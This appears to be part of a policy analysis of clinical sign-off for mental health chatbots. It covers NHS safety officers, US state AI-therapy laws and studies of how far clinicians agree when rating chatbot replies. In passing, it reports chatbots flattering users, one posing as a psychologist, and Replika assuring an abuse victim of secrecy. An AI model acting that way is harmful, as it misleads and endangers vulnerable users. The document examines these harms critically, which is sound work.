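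Suppose the developer announces an update in which a language model words the questions, to make the chatbot easier for patients to talk to. The developer's officer would look for new hazards, such as the model comforting a suicidal patient without giving them the crisis number, and approve a revised report. The trust's officer would then check whether the trust's safeguards still worked. If patients confided more in the new version, the weekend staff might not be able to handle all the alerts, even if the model's replies were perfect. The trust's executives would then decide whether to accept the update.

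The trust would have some warning of a change, because it asks developers for a roadmap of minor and major updates, mainly in case an update changes whether the product is a medical device. But it might not receive a new safety case. Several healthcare organisations told HSSIB that makers of prescribing software do not always supply one with an upgrade and may send only a release note. If the note said only that the chatbot now had "more natural questions", an officer would have little to assess.

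The trust might also change the chatbot itself, for instance by rewriting its questions. Several makers of prescribing software thought their responsibility for safety ended once a hospital adapted their product. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve every change to safety-critical software, including changes to its settings.

### Chatbots that patients find on their own

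NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the standards apply only in England, to developers who want the NHS to adopt their technology. They do not cover ChatGPT, Claude or a companion app that people choose for themselves, even while waiting for NHS therapy. A patient could use the trust's chatbot and ChatGPT on the same day, and only the trust's chatbot would need a safety case. OpenAI did not need an officer's approval for any of the changes to ChatGPT described earlier. But a trust that gave patients ChatGPT as part of their care would need a safety case for that use.

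It is also unclear which products the standards cover within the NHS. Later guidance limits them to products that affect care in "real-time or near-real-time", a condition that Oskrochi and colleagues note is absent from the original specification. A trust could argue that this excludes a questionnaire completed weeks before an appointment, but that argument would be weak for any chatbot that a suicidal patient might message.

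### How often NHS organisations follow the rule

In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom of information law to ask all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (which plan local services) how many digital products they used and which had safety case reports. They received 204 responses, covering 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten trusts counted as ten deployments, because each trust needs its own safety case.

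Only 17.3% of deployments had reports from both the manufacturer and the NHS organisation, and 70.1% had neither. In the typical trust, about a quarter of products had both. Some organisations did much better. CLCH's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems*, a community trust's reply to such a request, lists 32 of 48 systems as fully documented. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, the largest with 50 products, so the rule can be followed.

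These figures are probably right about the scale of the problem but not precise. Trusts reported their own figures and interpreted the rule differently, with one counting three products and another 1,115. The study covered all kinds of digital products and gave no separate figure for chatbots. Two of its authors, Grimes and Oskrochi, mention in *The NHS's digital blind spot* (2025) that they also do commercial work in the field, so they might benefit from stricter enforcement. But the numbers came from the NHS, and Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of Clinical Safety Officers, found them "alarming" but not surprising.

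A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous. The officers' council has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. An error in software that calculated patients' risk of heart disease went unnoticed or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. The council itself had warned that trusts' past failure to follow the standards could put patients at risk. Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025) reports that the warning followed a BBC investigation that found 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts.

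Hardly anyone checks whether trusts comply. HSSIB found that NHS England receives no information on compliance and takes no action when trusts fail to comply. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers, told HSSIB that it might confirm that a safety case existed but was unlikely to assess it, because that takes technical skill. HSSIB's predecessor had asked the commission in 2022 to consider including the standard in its inspections, and HSSIB made a similar recommendation in 2026. The NHS is stricter when buying some software. NHS England will not certify a supplier of software for general practice as compliant until the supplier has appointed an officer. But companies that want to join the national list of approved prescribing systems assess themselves.

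### Harm after a change

One example of a dangerous change comes from a hospital that had recently extended its prescribing software from adult wards to children's wards. HSSIB reports that a four-year-old girl there should have received 1,520 units of a blood-thinning drug twice a day but was prescribed 15,000, and five doses contributed to bleeding around her brain. The software steered doctors towards adult strengths of the drug and did not flag the overdose. Investigators found that the hospital had not clearly understood the hazards of the change, and they criticised how it applied the safety standards.

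The underlying software had not changed much, but the hospital had changed who it was for. Something similar could happen if a trust took a chatbot designed for adults with mild anxiety and offered it to teenagers who self-harm. A good officer should catch that kind of change, because it concerns patients more than code. Yet in 2025 HSSIB reviewed its investigations of patient record systems and found that hospitals had not always followed the standards when they upgraded or changed those systems.

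### Too few officers with too little time

NHS England has trained thousands of Clinical Safety Officers, but many do the work alongside another job. NHS trusts have an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent officers each and integrated care boards 0.4, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, which summarises a 2026 follow-up to the compliance study. BMJ Group reports that trusts' comments suggested officers often had less time for safety work than these totals implied. Eleven organisations had made the officer's job part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse, which gives the officer influence but hardly any spare time.

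The average trust in the original study had 107 products. If a full-time officer works 1,650 hours a year, 1.3 officers have about 20 hours a year for each product. A chatbot that changed every month would get less than two hours per change, even if the officers did nothing else. Trusts differ widely from the average, but an officer with this workload is unlikely to spend an afternoon talking to each new version.

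Training is also short, typically nine to 12 hours before officers qualify, much of it online and self-paced. That may be enough for an experienced clinician to learn to keep a hazard log, but it is not enough to learn to judge whether a company has tested a language model properly.

### Whether a signature improves the decision

An officer has more to lose than most employees. A doctor who knowingly approves a misleading safety case could lose their registration, and with it their career, whereas a product manager who did the same might only lose a job. This gives the officer a reason to read the evidence carefully, and a reason for refusing to sign that managers would find hard to dismiss.

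Writing the safety case may help even before anyone signs it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on how the exercise exposes unstated assumptions. But an engineer could question those assumptions too, so this is an argument for safety cases more than for clinicians' signatures.

The problem is that a company can employ the officer who approves its product. Oskrochi and colleagues want officers to be independent, as data protection officers are, and say that inexperienced ones struggle to challenge senior managers during a purchase or a development sprint. The NHS arrangement partly addresses this because the trust has its own officer, whom the supplier does not pay. But the trust may badly want the chatbot, as the short-staffed therapy service did. Its officer also depends on the supplier's documents, and HSSIB heard that some suppliers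 withhold these as confidential until the trust signs a contract.

In *Via media*, Holbein, Hammack and colleagues (2019) recommend independent safety officers for medical studies that need more than minimal oversight but less than a large commercial trial. A similar arrangement for chatbots could let the company's own officer approve a new crisis number, but require an outside clinician to approve a new model.

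Officers also sign what other people have prepared, which is unavoidable because no clinician can run every test. A hospital consultant relies on laboratory results in much the same way, but can usually order another test or examine the patient. An officer with two hours and a release note can only trust the company. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody had updated after the system changed. They did not measure how common these were, so even some of the 17.3% of deployments with both reports may have had little scrutiny.

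An officer's incentives may favour signing. Refusing annoys colleagues immediately, while a careless approval will probably never be discovered, because nobody inspects the documents and it is hard to trace a patient's decline to one chatbot update. Neither the compliance study nor HSSIB's investigation describes an officer who was disciplined over a safety case. If regulators started punishing officers, some might refuse useful updates, since nobody would blame them for the harm an old version kept doing.

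The compliance figures don't show whether personal accountability works. Officers everywhere have a registration to lose, yet compliance ranges from none to 100%, so the threat of losing it is clearly not enough to get safety cases written. It might still make officers more careful with the safety cases they sign. To find out, researchers would have to compare the quality of safety cases, or the harm from products with and without them, and Oskrochi and colleagues did neither.

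One proposal is a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports. Other clinicians could then see what a clinical safety officer had approved and easily spot copied or outdated reports. This would probably do more to make officers careful than the remote prospect of losing their registration.

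## State laws that put a licensed clinician between chatbot and patient

In the NHS, a clinician approves documents about a product and should do so again when a change alters the risk. American states have instead mostly relied on therapist licensing, with laws that control who may treat a patient and what a company may sell as therapy. A state can therefore require a clinician to check the advice that software drafts for one patient without requiring a clinician to check an update that changes its advice to everyone.

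*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Utah is not on the list because it allows such chatbots and regulates how companies offer them. California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have required a licensed professional to approve much of what AI does in therapy, but the governor vetoed it.

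### What the laws make clinicians do

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. A therapist may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. If the software's maker changes the model, the therapist must still review and approve each plan, but doesn't have to approve the change or know about it.

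Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, targets companies more directly. They may not claim that their AI can provide mental health care, or offer AI programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Clinicians may use AI for administrative work but must check the results themselves.

*California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes the 2026 laws of Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as similar to Illinois's. If a law does ban chatbot therapy, there is no lawful product whose updates a clinician could sign off on. But the word "ban" is used loosely. The Illinois and Nevada laws are both called bans, though Illinois mainly restricts what therapists may delegate, while Nevada mainly restricts what companies may build and claim.

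The table compares the three laws of 2025 with California's vetoed bill, SB 903.

| Law | Review each output | Supervise treatment | Take part in development and testing | Approve updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, for treatment plans and recommendations | Yes, a licensed professional must conduct the therapy | No | No |
| Nevada | Yes, for administrative work done with AI | AI may not provide the care | No | No |
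| Utah | No | No | Yes, if the company wants a legal defence | Only if the company's own policy requires it |
| California's SB 903 (vetoed) | Yes for treatment plans, unclear for conversations | Yes, when a professional uses AI in therapy | No | No |

### Utah's legal defence

Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, covers generative chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe could do so. The company must tell users they are talking to AI, and it faces limits on how it can use their data and advertise to them.

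The law also offers companies a defence against some legal claims. To use it, a company must write a policy for its chatbot, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed mental health therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. It must also provide for testing before public release and regularly afterwards, and for regular, objective safety reviews.

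This is closer to sign-off on changes than anything in the other three rows, because it involves clinicians in the product itself and continues after launch. But a company can include therapists in a review and still reject their advice, as OpenAI did with its well-being council over adult mode. The law also lets the company decide how many therapists to involve and which updates to show them.

A company could go further and state in its policy that a named therapist must approve every behaviour change before release. It would then risk losing the defence if it released an update without that approval, which would give the therapist's refusal some legal weight. But its lawyers would probably advise it to describe the therapists' role in general terms, because a stricter promise is easier to break and the law offers no extra protection for making one.

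The tests are also supposed to ensure that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. There is no agreed figure for how often therapists say something harmful, so a company has a lot of freedom in deciding what to measure. A therapist on the review team could at least insist that the tests include the situations therapists worry about most, such as a patient who hints at suicide and then changes the subject.

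### How California wrote its bill

Steve Padilla, a state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 903 in January 2026. Its early drafts were about as strict as Illinois's law, and the final version had the same title. The first draft would have let only licensed professionals offer therapy to the public, including online with AI, and would have let a state department impose civil penalties, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026).

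By June the bill prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or judging how urgently someone needed therapy. AI could hold therapeutic conversations only with the FDA's approval. Of the listed activities, a clinician could authorise only recommendations, assessments or treatment plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) explains that amendments in July applied the phrase "without review and approval by a licensed professional" to the whole list. For most of these activities, the amendments therefore relaxed the ban by allowing them with a clinician's approval.

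It is unclear what the professional would have had to approve. For treatment plans, the natural reading is that someone would have read each plan. For conversations, a therapist might have had to approve each message before the patient saw it, or might have approved the chatbot once and let it talk. The enrolled text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, gives some support to the second reading, because its list of exceptions refers to "prior review and approval" of the use of AI for a task, not of each result. The bill's rules on approval did not mention updates, so if a therapist could approve the use once, it is uncertain whether that approval would still apply after the model changed.

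The bill also did not require much seniority. Its 18 categories of licensed professional included psychiatrists and psychologists, but also supervised counselling trainees and social work interns. An intern may be capable of spotting a poor treatment plan, but approving a new language model for a whole clinic is a different job, and a rule that covered updates would have needed a stricter definition of licensed professional.

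The bill did address one problem with updates. A therapist whose employer required them to use an AI tool would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by a feature they couldn't control. The employer would have had to ensure that the tool was deployed lawfully. Suppose a clinic used software to write up therapy sessions, and an overnight update made it label each patient's mood. The bill allowed software to write notes with the patient's consent, but required a professional's approval for it to detect emotions, so the update could have put the clinic in breach without any action by its staff. A careful clinic would therefore have asked its supplier for notice of changes, which the bill did not require suppliers to give.

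### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill, along with a health workers' union. School counsellors, a parents' association and a privacy group also supported it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, would support the bill if the legislature amended it, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

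The bill's opponents included the technology industry group TechNet, the state chamber of commerce and the telehealth company Teladoc. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association also opposed it, so clinicians were on both sides. The two associations wrote that licensing law already prohibited psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill could obstruct screening and scheduling tools that helped patients reach the right care.

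The first objection is only partly convincing. In 2025 California passed AB 489, which forbids AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing their advice. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) reported continuing concern about chatbots that claimed to be doctors and psychologists despite recent legislation. But if companies were ignoring the existing law, enforcing it might have been better than passing another.

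The second objection was stronger, and the legislature seems to have taken some notice. The version that reached the governor allowed AI to give someone a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional without prior approval, as long as it did not use the score to judge the person's condition or how urgent their case was. AI could also book appointments and suggest that a distressed person talk to a professional.

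The final votes were 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. LegiScan's history doesn't include his reasons. The legislature could override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which the bill had easily exceeded, but such overrides are rare.

Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed AB 1979, and The Professions Cloud's guidance for therapists, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), covers both decisions. He also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, and two bills that create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of SB 1119 can sue. Outside audits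 could cover products that no therapist uses, which SB 903 would hardly have affected. But an audit helps against a bad update only if it happens soon after the change, and a software auditor may miss problems that a child psychologist would notice.

### Reviewing replies or reviewing updates

Most of these laws require a clinician to check what AI produces for a particular patient. The clinician knows the patient and can stop a bad plan before it does harm. Because the clinician checks every result, they can catch a fault whether it came from a planned update, an accident or an unannounced change by the supplier.

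The cost grows with the number of patients. In Woebot's trial of generated replies, each participant received about 27 in two weeks, or 13.5 a week. If a therapist had to approve every reply and took a minute over each, 100 patients would require this many hours a week:

$$\frac{100 \times 13.5 \times 1}{60} = 22.5$$

For 10,000 patients it would be 2,250 hours, the work of 60 full-time therapists. A clinician who spent 40 hours testing a monthly update would spend the same time whether the chatbot had 100 patients or a million.

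Patients would also have to wait. Someone who writes at three in the morning would not get an answer until a therapist next checked the queue, which removes much of the reason for offering a chatbot. Therapist review is less of a problem for treatment plans, because a patient can usually wait a day for one and a therapist would have to read it anyway.

Reviewing replies is also a poor way to detect a change in the product. Suppose an update causes one dangerous reply in 1,000, and a therapist with 20 patients using the chatbot reads 270 replies a week. The therapist would see a dangerous reply about once every four weeks, correct it, and probably regard it as a one-off. Across 500 such therapists there would be about 135 dangerous replies a week, but the pattern would be obvious only if somebody collected their reports. None of the three 2025 laws requires therapists to tell the developer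 what they correct.

A clinician who reviews an update can more easily see patterns in the chatbot's behaviour by putting the same hard cases to the old and new versions, but cannot see how it will respond to a particular patient's history. If a chatbot talks to patients directly, it would be better for one clinician to approve the new version and another to follow the patient's progress. Limbic's Unpacked, an AI service that delivers CBT by telephone, already has a clinician responsible for each patient, but Illinois's law would still seem to prohibit its therapeutic conversations. SB 903 would probably have required a professional's approval, because it exempted only conversations with products that the FDA had approved or cleared, and Unpacked is in a pilot for products with neither approval nor clearance.

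### Protection and access

One argument for requiring a clinician is accountability. Therapists train for years, owe duties to each patient and can lose their licence for neglecting those duties. In a 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the American Psychological Association argued that licensing exists to protect consumers, so the ban on unlicensed people calling themselves psychologists should also apply to chatbots.

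The committee described a lawsuit in which the parents of a Texas boy with autism alleged that a chatbot character posing as a psychologist had told him it was as if his "entire childhood" had been stolen, after he asked about a conflict with his parents. A human psychologist who said this would have had to justify it to a licensing board. These are allegations about an entertainment product, so the case is stronger evidence against false credentials than against chatbots that clinicians have designed and tested.

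In November 2025 the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on generative chatbots and wellness apps. The association concluded that these products lacked the evidence and regulation needed to ensure users' safety, and warned people not to rely on them in place of a qualified professional. It called for rigorous research and special protection for children and other vulnerable people. It also argued that technology should not distract from fixing the mental health system, which is a fair response to companies that present their product as the solution to a shortage of therapists.

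The Assembly committee cited a survey in which more than 90% of responding psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal, disrupt grieving and worsen delusions or self-harm among people in crisis. The survey did not measure what had happened to patients. The respondents may also have had an interest in the answer, and Padilla presented SB 903 partly as a way to stop AI from replacing licensed professionals.

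Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report difficulty getting care, for reasons such as cost and stigma, according to research the committee cited. Robert Boykin of TechNet objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that helped patients reach care faster, even though every county in California was short of behavioural health workers. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the difference between a clinician and an automated response could be life-altering, and that chatbots might mishandle a crisis.

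Both can be right, because a chatbot may be worse than a therapist but better than nothing. The committee reported that studies of therapy chatbots found small to moderate improvements, mostly in people with low to moderate problems. It put the effect at about half that of ordinary CBT, a comparison it took from a blog post. For someone with mild anxiety and a six-month wait, half the effect now may be better than waiting, but a chatbot could be worse than nothing for someone who is suicidal if it delays a call for help.

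When a law removes therapy apps, many of their users will turn to ChatGPT, which is free and always available, rather than wait for a therapist. If the app they lost had clinicians on its staff, the law may have moved them to a product that received less clinical attention for their particular problem. This is the best argument against strict bans, but it applies much less to sign-off on updates, because people could still use the current version at any hour and only the new one would be delayed.

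### Enforcement and what companies did

Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 and Nevada up to $15,000 for each violation. Those are serious sums for a small app company, but a large one might barely notice a single fine.

Companies responded quickly. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Slingshot AI had blocked its support app, Ash, in Illinois. In a message to people who downloaded it there, the company urged them to complain to their legislators, arguing that the law banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots alone. Another company, Earkick, stopped using terms that suggested its product was a counsellor and called it a chatbot for self-care.

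Slingshot had an interest in blaming the law, but its complaint has some merit. Earkick's response is more worrying for anyone who hoped the laws would make chatbots safer, because changing a chatbot's description does not change its replies. The new description may still give users a more realistic idea of what they are talking to.

Enforcement in California would have depended on the boards that license therapists. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 903* (2026) gives no estimate of the costs, which might be significant, because they would depend on how many complaints the boards received. Complaints are a weak defence against bad updates because patients rarely know that a chatbot has changed, and someone whose delusions it has encouraged may be happy with it.

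Workers inside a clinic can see when software starts doing a job that a clinician used to do, but nobody is in that position when a person uses a chatbot alone at home. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, for example, complained to California regulators about Kaiser Permanente, a large healthcare provider, alleging that it used an automated algorithm to decide how urgently people needed mental health care.

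### Updates to general-purpose chatbots

SB 903 would have made little difference to most chatbot conversations about mental health. It defined psychotherapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting to diagnose or treat a problem, and excluded general wellness guidance. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't stop crying is not in a clinical or professional setting, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy.

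An April version of the bill was broader and counted "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as therapeutic communication, according to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). Illinois's law uses similar words, but its definition also requires a clinical or professional setting, so it probably would not have covered HH, the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, either. If a legislature dropped that condition, its law would cover too much, because almost any friendly chatbot offers reassurance to an unhappy person.

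Laws based on what a company claims are also easy to satisfy without changing what the chatbot does. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening and answers sad or anxious messages with reassurance and advice. If its creator renamed it "Good Listener" and removed the claim of expertise, the chatbot would be much harder to call therapy, even if it gave the same advice. An update could then make the advice worse without needing a clinician's approval.

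California already has a law that avoids this difficulty. SB 243, which Padilla also wrote, covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship, whether or not the company mentions therapy. Their operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The head of Headspace, which has a mental health chatbot called Ebb, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance" (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

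A state could add a narrow form of sign-off to that law by requiring a named clinician to approve any change to the protocol. The clinician would also have to test any new model against the protocol before approving it. These requirements would cover companion chatbots not sold as therapy, and perhaps some general-purpose chatbots. They would still have missed HH, which passed OpenAI's tests on suicide.

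## What clinicians detect in chatbot replies and how far they agree

Whether clinicians test a new model against a suicide protocol or in open conversation, sign-off relies on them noticing bad replies and on the verdict not depending too much on which clinician the company asked. Five studies from 2026 measured how far clinicians agree about chatbots' replies. Agreement ranged from poor to good, and seems to depend a lot on how specific the questions were.

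In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists scored replies for qualities such as empathy and potential harm. The other four studies mainly tested whether software could do the scoring, and measured agreement between clinicians for comparison. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated how concerning individual replies were. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gave clinicians lists of things a good reply to a suicidal person should do. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a set of simulated conversations about suicide with rules for scoring them. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) also covered self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse.

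| Study | Reviewers | Material | Scale | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies | Eight 5-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 clinicians | Single replies within conversations (488 ratings) | Degree of concern | ICC 0.31 |
| Rein and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Final replies in 75 conversations | Each criterion met or not | Kappa 0.64 |
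| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 conversations | Four grades on each of five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |
| Vowels and colleagues | 6 clinicians, some of them trainees | 151 conversations | 47 rubric items | 89.4%, not corrected for chance |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to Cohen's kappa but works with more than two reviewers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Like kappa, both equal 1 when reviewers agree perfectly. Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and Bentley and colleagues consider an alpha of at least 0.70 reliable.

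### Why 75% agreement can mean very little

Developers often publish only raw agreement, as OpenAI did when it reported 71% to 77% for its own clinicians. Suppose two clinicians read the same 200 replies, most of which are acceptable, and each rejects 30.

| | Second clinician accepts | Second clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician accepts | 145 | 25 |
| First clinician rejects | 25 | 5 |

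They agree on 150 replies, which is 75%. But two people who each rejected 30 replies at random would agree on about 149, because they would usually both accept. Kappa is therefore almost zero:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.02$$

The two clinicians rejected 55 replies between them, but only five were rejected by both. A company that consulted only the first clinician would fix 30 of these replies and release the 25 that only the second rejected.

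In the VERA-MH study, any two clinicians gave the same grade about 83% of the time. They used all four grades fairly often, so chance would have produced only about 28% agreement. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77.

The 89.4% in K-Bench is harder to interpret. Clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on the items about clinical judgement, but the chatbots on K-Bench's public leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 on those items. When almost every reply passes, reviewers will almost always agree, even if they would disagree about the rare failure. Raw agreement is even less informative when the sample is small. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports 77% agreement between an automated grader and experts on 30 items, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

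### Specific questions help

In an early phase of VERA-MH's development, clinicians' ratings matched 48% of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk and 36% of the time on whether it responded appropriately, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them so that each answer led to the next. *VERA-MH* (2026) says these changes helped raise agreement. The six clinicians in the later study also worked for the same company, Spring Health, trained together and got feedback after each batch, so clinicians who had never met would probably agree less.

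Unclear wording causes some of the disagreement between clinicians. In DistressBench, they agreed least (75.1%) on whether a reply had recognised the person's distress, because nobody had specified whether the chatbot had to name the distress or could just respond as if it had understood. Adding a sentence of guidance on this point might fix the problem.

Clinicians seem to agree less on other judgements. The clinicians in K-Bench agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a person's suicide risk was. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each message in a conversation separately, and found the labels too unreliable to use. Unreliable message labels are a problem for sign-off because a developer needs to know where a conversation went wrong to fix it.

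Even with good questions, clinicians sometimes disagree completely. In about 5% of comparisons in the VERA-MH study, one clinician gave the best grade and another gave the worst.

### Error or different schools of treatment

Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes before scoring replies. Psychiatrist A still scored a reply higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. Tiredness or carelessness alone would not explain this gap, because the differences would then go in both directions about equally often.

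In interviews, A said they first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure. C put more weight on the person's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. C therefore gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

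The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap was small, about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, but a wrong approval could do the most damage where the topic is suicide or self-harm.

This is good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, but three people cannot represent three schools of psychiatry. C might just be a strict marker. The psychiatrists also rated each reply only once, so we can't know how often they would have given the same reply a different score the second time. A low ICC also partly reflects a lack of variation, because a reviewer who gives nearly every reply the same score produces scores that can hardly rise and fall with the others'.

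High agreement between raters can also hide differences between clinical schools. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven yes-or-no questions about replies to people with psychosis, developed with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people applied them to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80. One of the questions treats it as a fault if the chatbot challenges a delusion. OpenAI's published example of a good reply would fail that question, because it told a frightened user that no aircraft could steal their thoughts. The high kappa means that both people understood the rule, but some clinicians might still reject it.

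### What this means for a single signature

To the extent that disagreement is error, more reviewers will help. If one reviewer's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviewers' scores has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Across all eight scales, the ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. It would take about nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues would call excellent. Few companies would pay nine psychiatrists to review every update, but they could use a larger panel for a new model and a single clinician for a small edit.

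If the clinicians disagree because they belong to different schools, averaging their ratings produces a compromise that may match nobody's view of good treatment. A company could also get the answer it wants by choosing its clinician. With a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, A would have accepted nearly every reply in the study, while C would have rejected at least 92% of them. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before rating. When a clinician signs off on changes, the company could publish the standard its clinician applies, so that outsiders could object to it.

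Having the same clinician judge the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, would also help. A strict reviewer would mark both down equally, so a difference in scores would more likely reflect the update. If the company changed reviewers between versions, a more lenient one could make a worse model look better.

### What clinicians notice and ordinary tests miss

People who work with patients can find faults in chatbot replies quickly, even if they would not agree on a score. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight people to try Wysa and Replika in scenarios from their own work. The participants included trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists, a social worker and crisis line volunteers, so not all were clinicians.

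When a social worker pretended to be a victim of abuse, Wysa suggested a grounding exercise, and Replika told her that nobody would find out about their messages. She knew that abusers often search their victims' phones, so she saw the danger in a promise that might look kind to others. A filter for forbidden content would probably let both replies through.

The group broadly distrusted both chatbots, but seven participants' trust scores for Replika ranged from 25 to 73. They also knew which product they were using and had no replies from a human therapist for comparison. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals rated replies without knowing their source, and gave GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 for overall quality and a human therapist's 3.52. Some of the faults that professionals notice in chatbots may therefore be common in therapists' replies too, at least when read out of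 context.

Clinicians can turn what they notice into tests. For DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages in 718 conversations and edited about 6,900 criteria, most of which a model had drafted. Rein and colleagues then tested 25 models. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those about calming the situation down. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the criteria required, which a test for harmful content alone would have missed. Most of these conversations still offered some route to help, but 5.5% offered none.

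The median model also met only 8.3% of the criteria about disclaimers. This is less worrying because A and C disagreed about whether a chatbot needs to remind people what it is. The model that drafted the criteria was instructed to write one for each of seven categories, including disclaimers, so the low score may partly reflect the benchmark designers' priorities.

### Where automated graders do as well or better

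Once clinicians have written the criteria, software can apply them about as consistently as another clinician would. In the VERA-MH study, agreement (alpha) between GPT-4o's grades and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. Rein, Weilnhammer, Vowels and their respective colleagues also found that software graders agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other. Some of this advantage is artificial, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's opinion. The DistressBench grader also combined three models by majority vote. Graders are, however, very consistent across repeated runs. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four graders five times on the same conversations, alpha was between 0.92 and 0.98.

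Graders can also cover far more material than clinicians. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to mark 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. A clinician spending ten minutes on each would need more than three years of full-time work. Ten clinicians had first reviewed 30 conversations, and the grader matched their majority view on 91% of decisions. But most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about an actual reply, alpha was 0.66.

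Some graders are too generous. In *Mind Companion*, the grader gave GPT-5.2 a score of 6.65, while professionals gave it 5.30, though both ranked the replies in the same order. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* found a similar pattern in older models. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated closely with those of suicide experts (0.93), but it scored 40 of 48 replies more favourably than they did. A generous grader can still help compare two versions of a chatbot, but if clinicians set a pass mark using their own scores, it will pass too many replies.

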